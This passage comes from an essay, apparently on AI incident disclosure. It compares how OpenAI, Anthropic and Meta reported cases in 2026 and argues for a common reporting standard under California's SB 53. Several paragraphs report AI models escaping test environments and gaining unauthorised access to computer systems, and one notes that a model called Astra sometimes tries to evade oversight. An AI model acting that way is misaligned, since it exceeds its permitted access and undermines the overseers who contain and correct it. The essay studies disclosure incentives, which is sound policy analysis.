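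Anthropic's assessment is weaker evidence of candour than OpenAI's report, because the institute held the transcripts and could have contradicted a flattering account. For the same reason, readers have better grounds to believe what the assessment says about the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts the company's earlier and more voluntary disclosure, on 30 July, of three other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to computer systems. Even that disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, when such news was less unusual and reporters were looking for more of it.

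### Whether candour makes a company look worse

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping their test environments. KQED pointed out that the silence of Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta reported an incident within days. Ranking the companies by their number of known escapes would therefore have partly penalized them for being honest.

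Suppose two developers each have 20 similar incidents in a year. One looks hard for them, finds 16 and publishes them all. The other barely looks, finds 4 and publishes 2. The first appears eight times as dangerous, although it is probably safer because it knows what to fix. Headlines can make a developer that discloses problems look even worse. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* included the fact that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, which OpenAI had disclosed in its own launch material.

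In the earlier calculation, frequent small disclosures also look worse than a single one. If a company has ten faults and loses 5 points for each one it announces, it loses 50 points by disclosing them all. If it hides all ten and each has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one comes out is about 40 per cent, and the expected loss is only 16 points. This probably makes concealment look better than it is, because investigators who find one hidden fault tend to look for others, and people react less to the tenth minor announcement than to the first. But it suggests that a company's concern for its reputation won't reliably lead it to disclose routine faults, even if it is enough to make it disclose the largest incidents.

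A common standard would require every developer to report the same kinds of event. Publishing a near miss would then look like ordinary compliance, and leaving one out would be a violation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened. One reason may be that a company that already discloses incidents has something to gain from a law that makes its competitors do the same.

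The standard would need to define an incident precisely and require companies to report a rate, such as incidents per hour of agent activity, so that a large company does not look dangerous merely because it runs more tests. Inspectors would also have to check a random sample of logs, especially at companies that reported no incidents. SB 53 provides little of this. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures about how they manage catastrophic risk. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the act, say that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

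California's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 did not trigger the reporting rule, so the summary could leave out all of them. Someone who read only the summary might conclude that there were few incidents that year.
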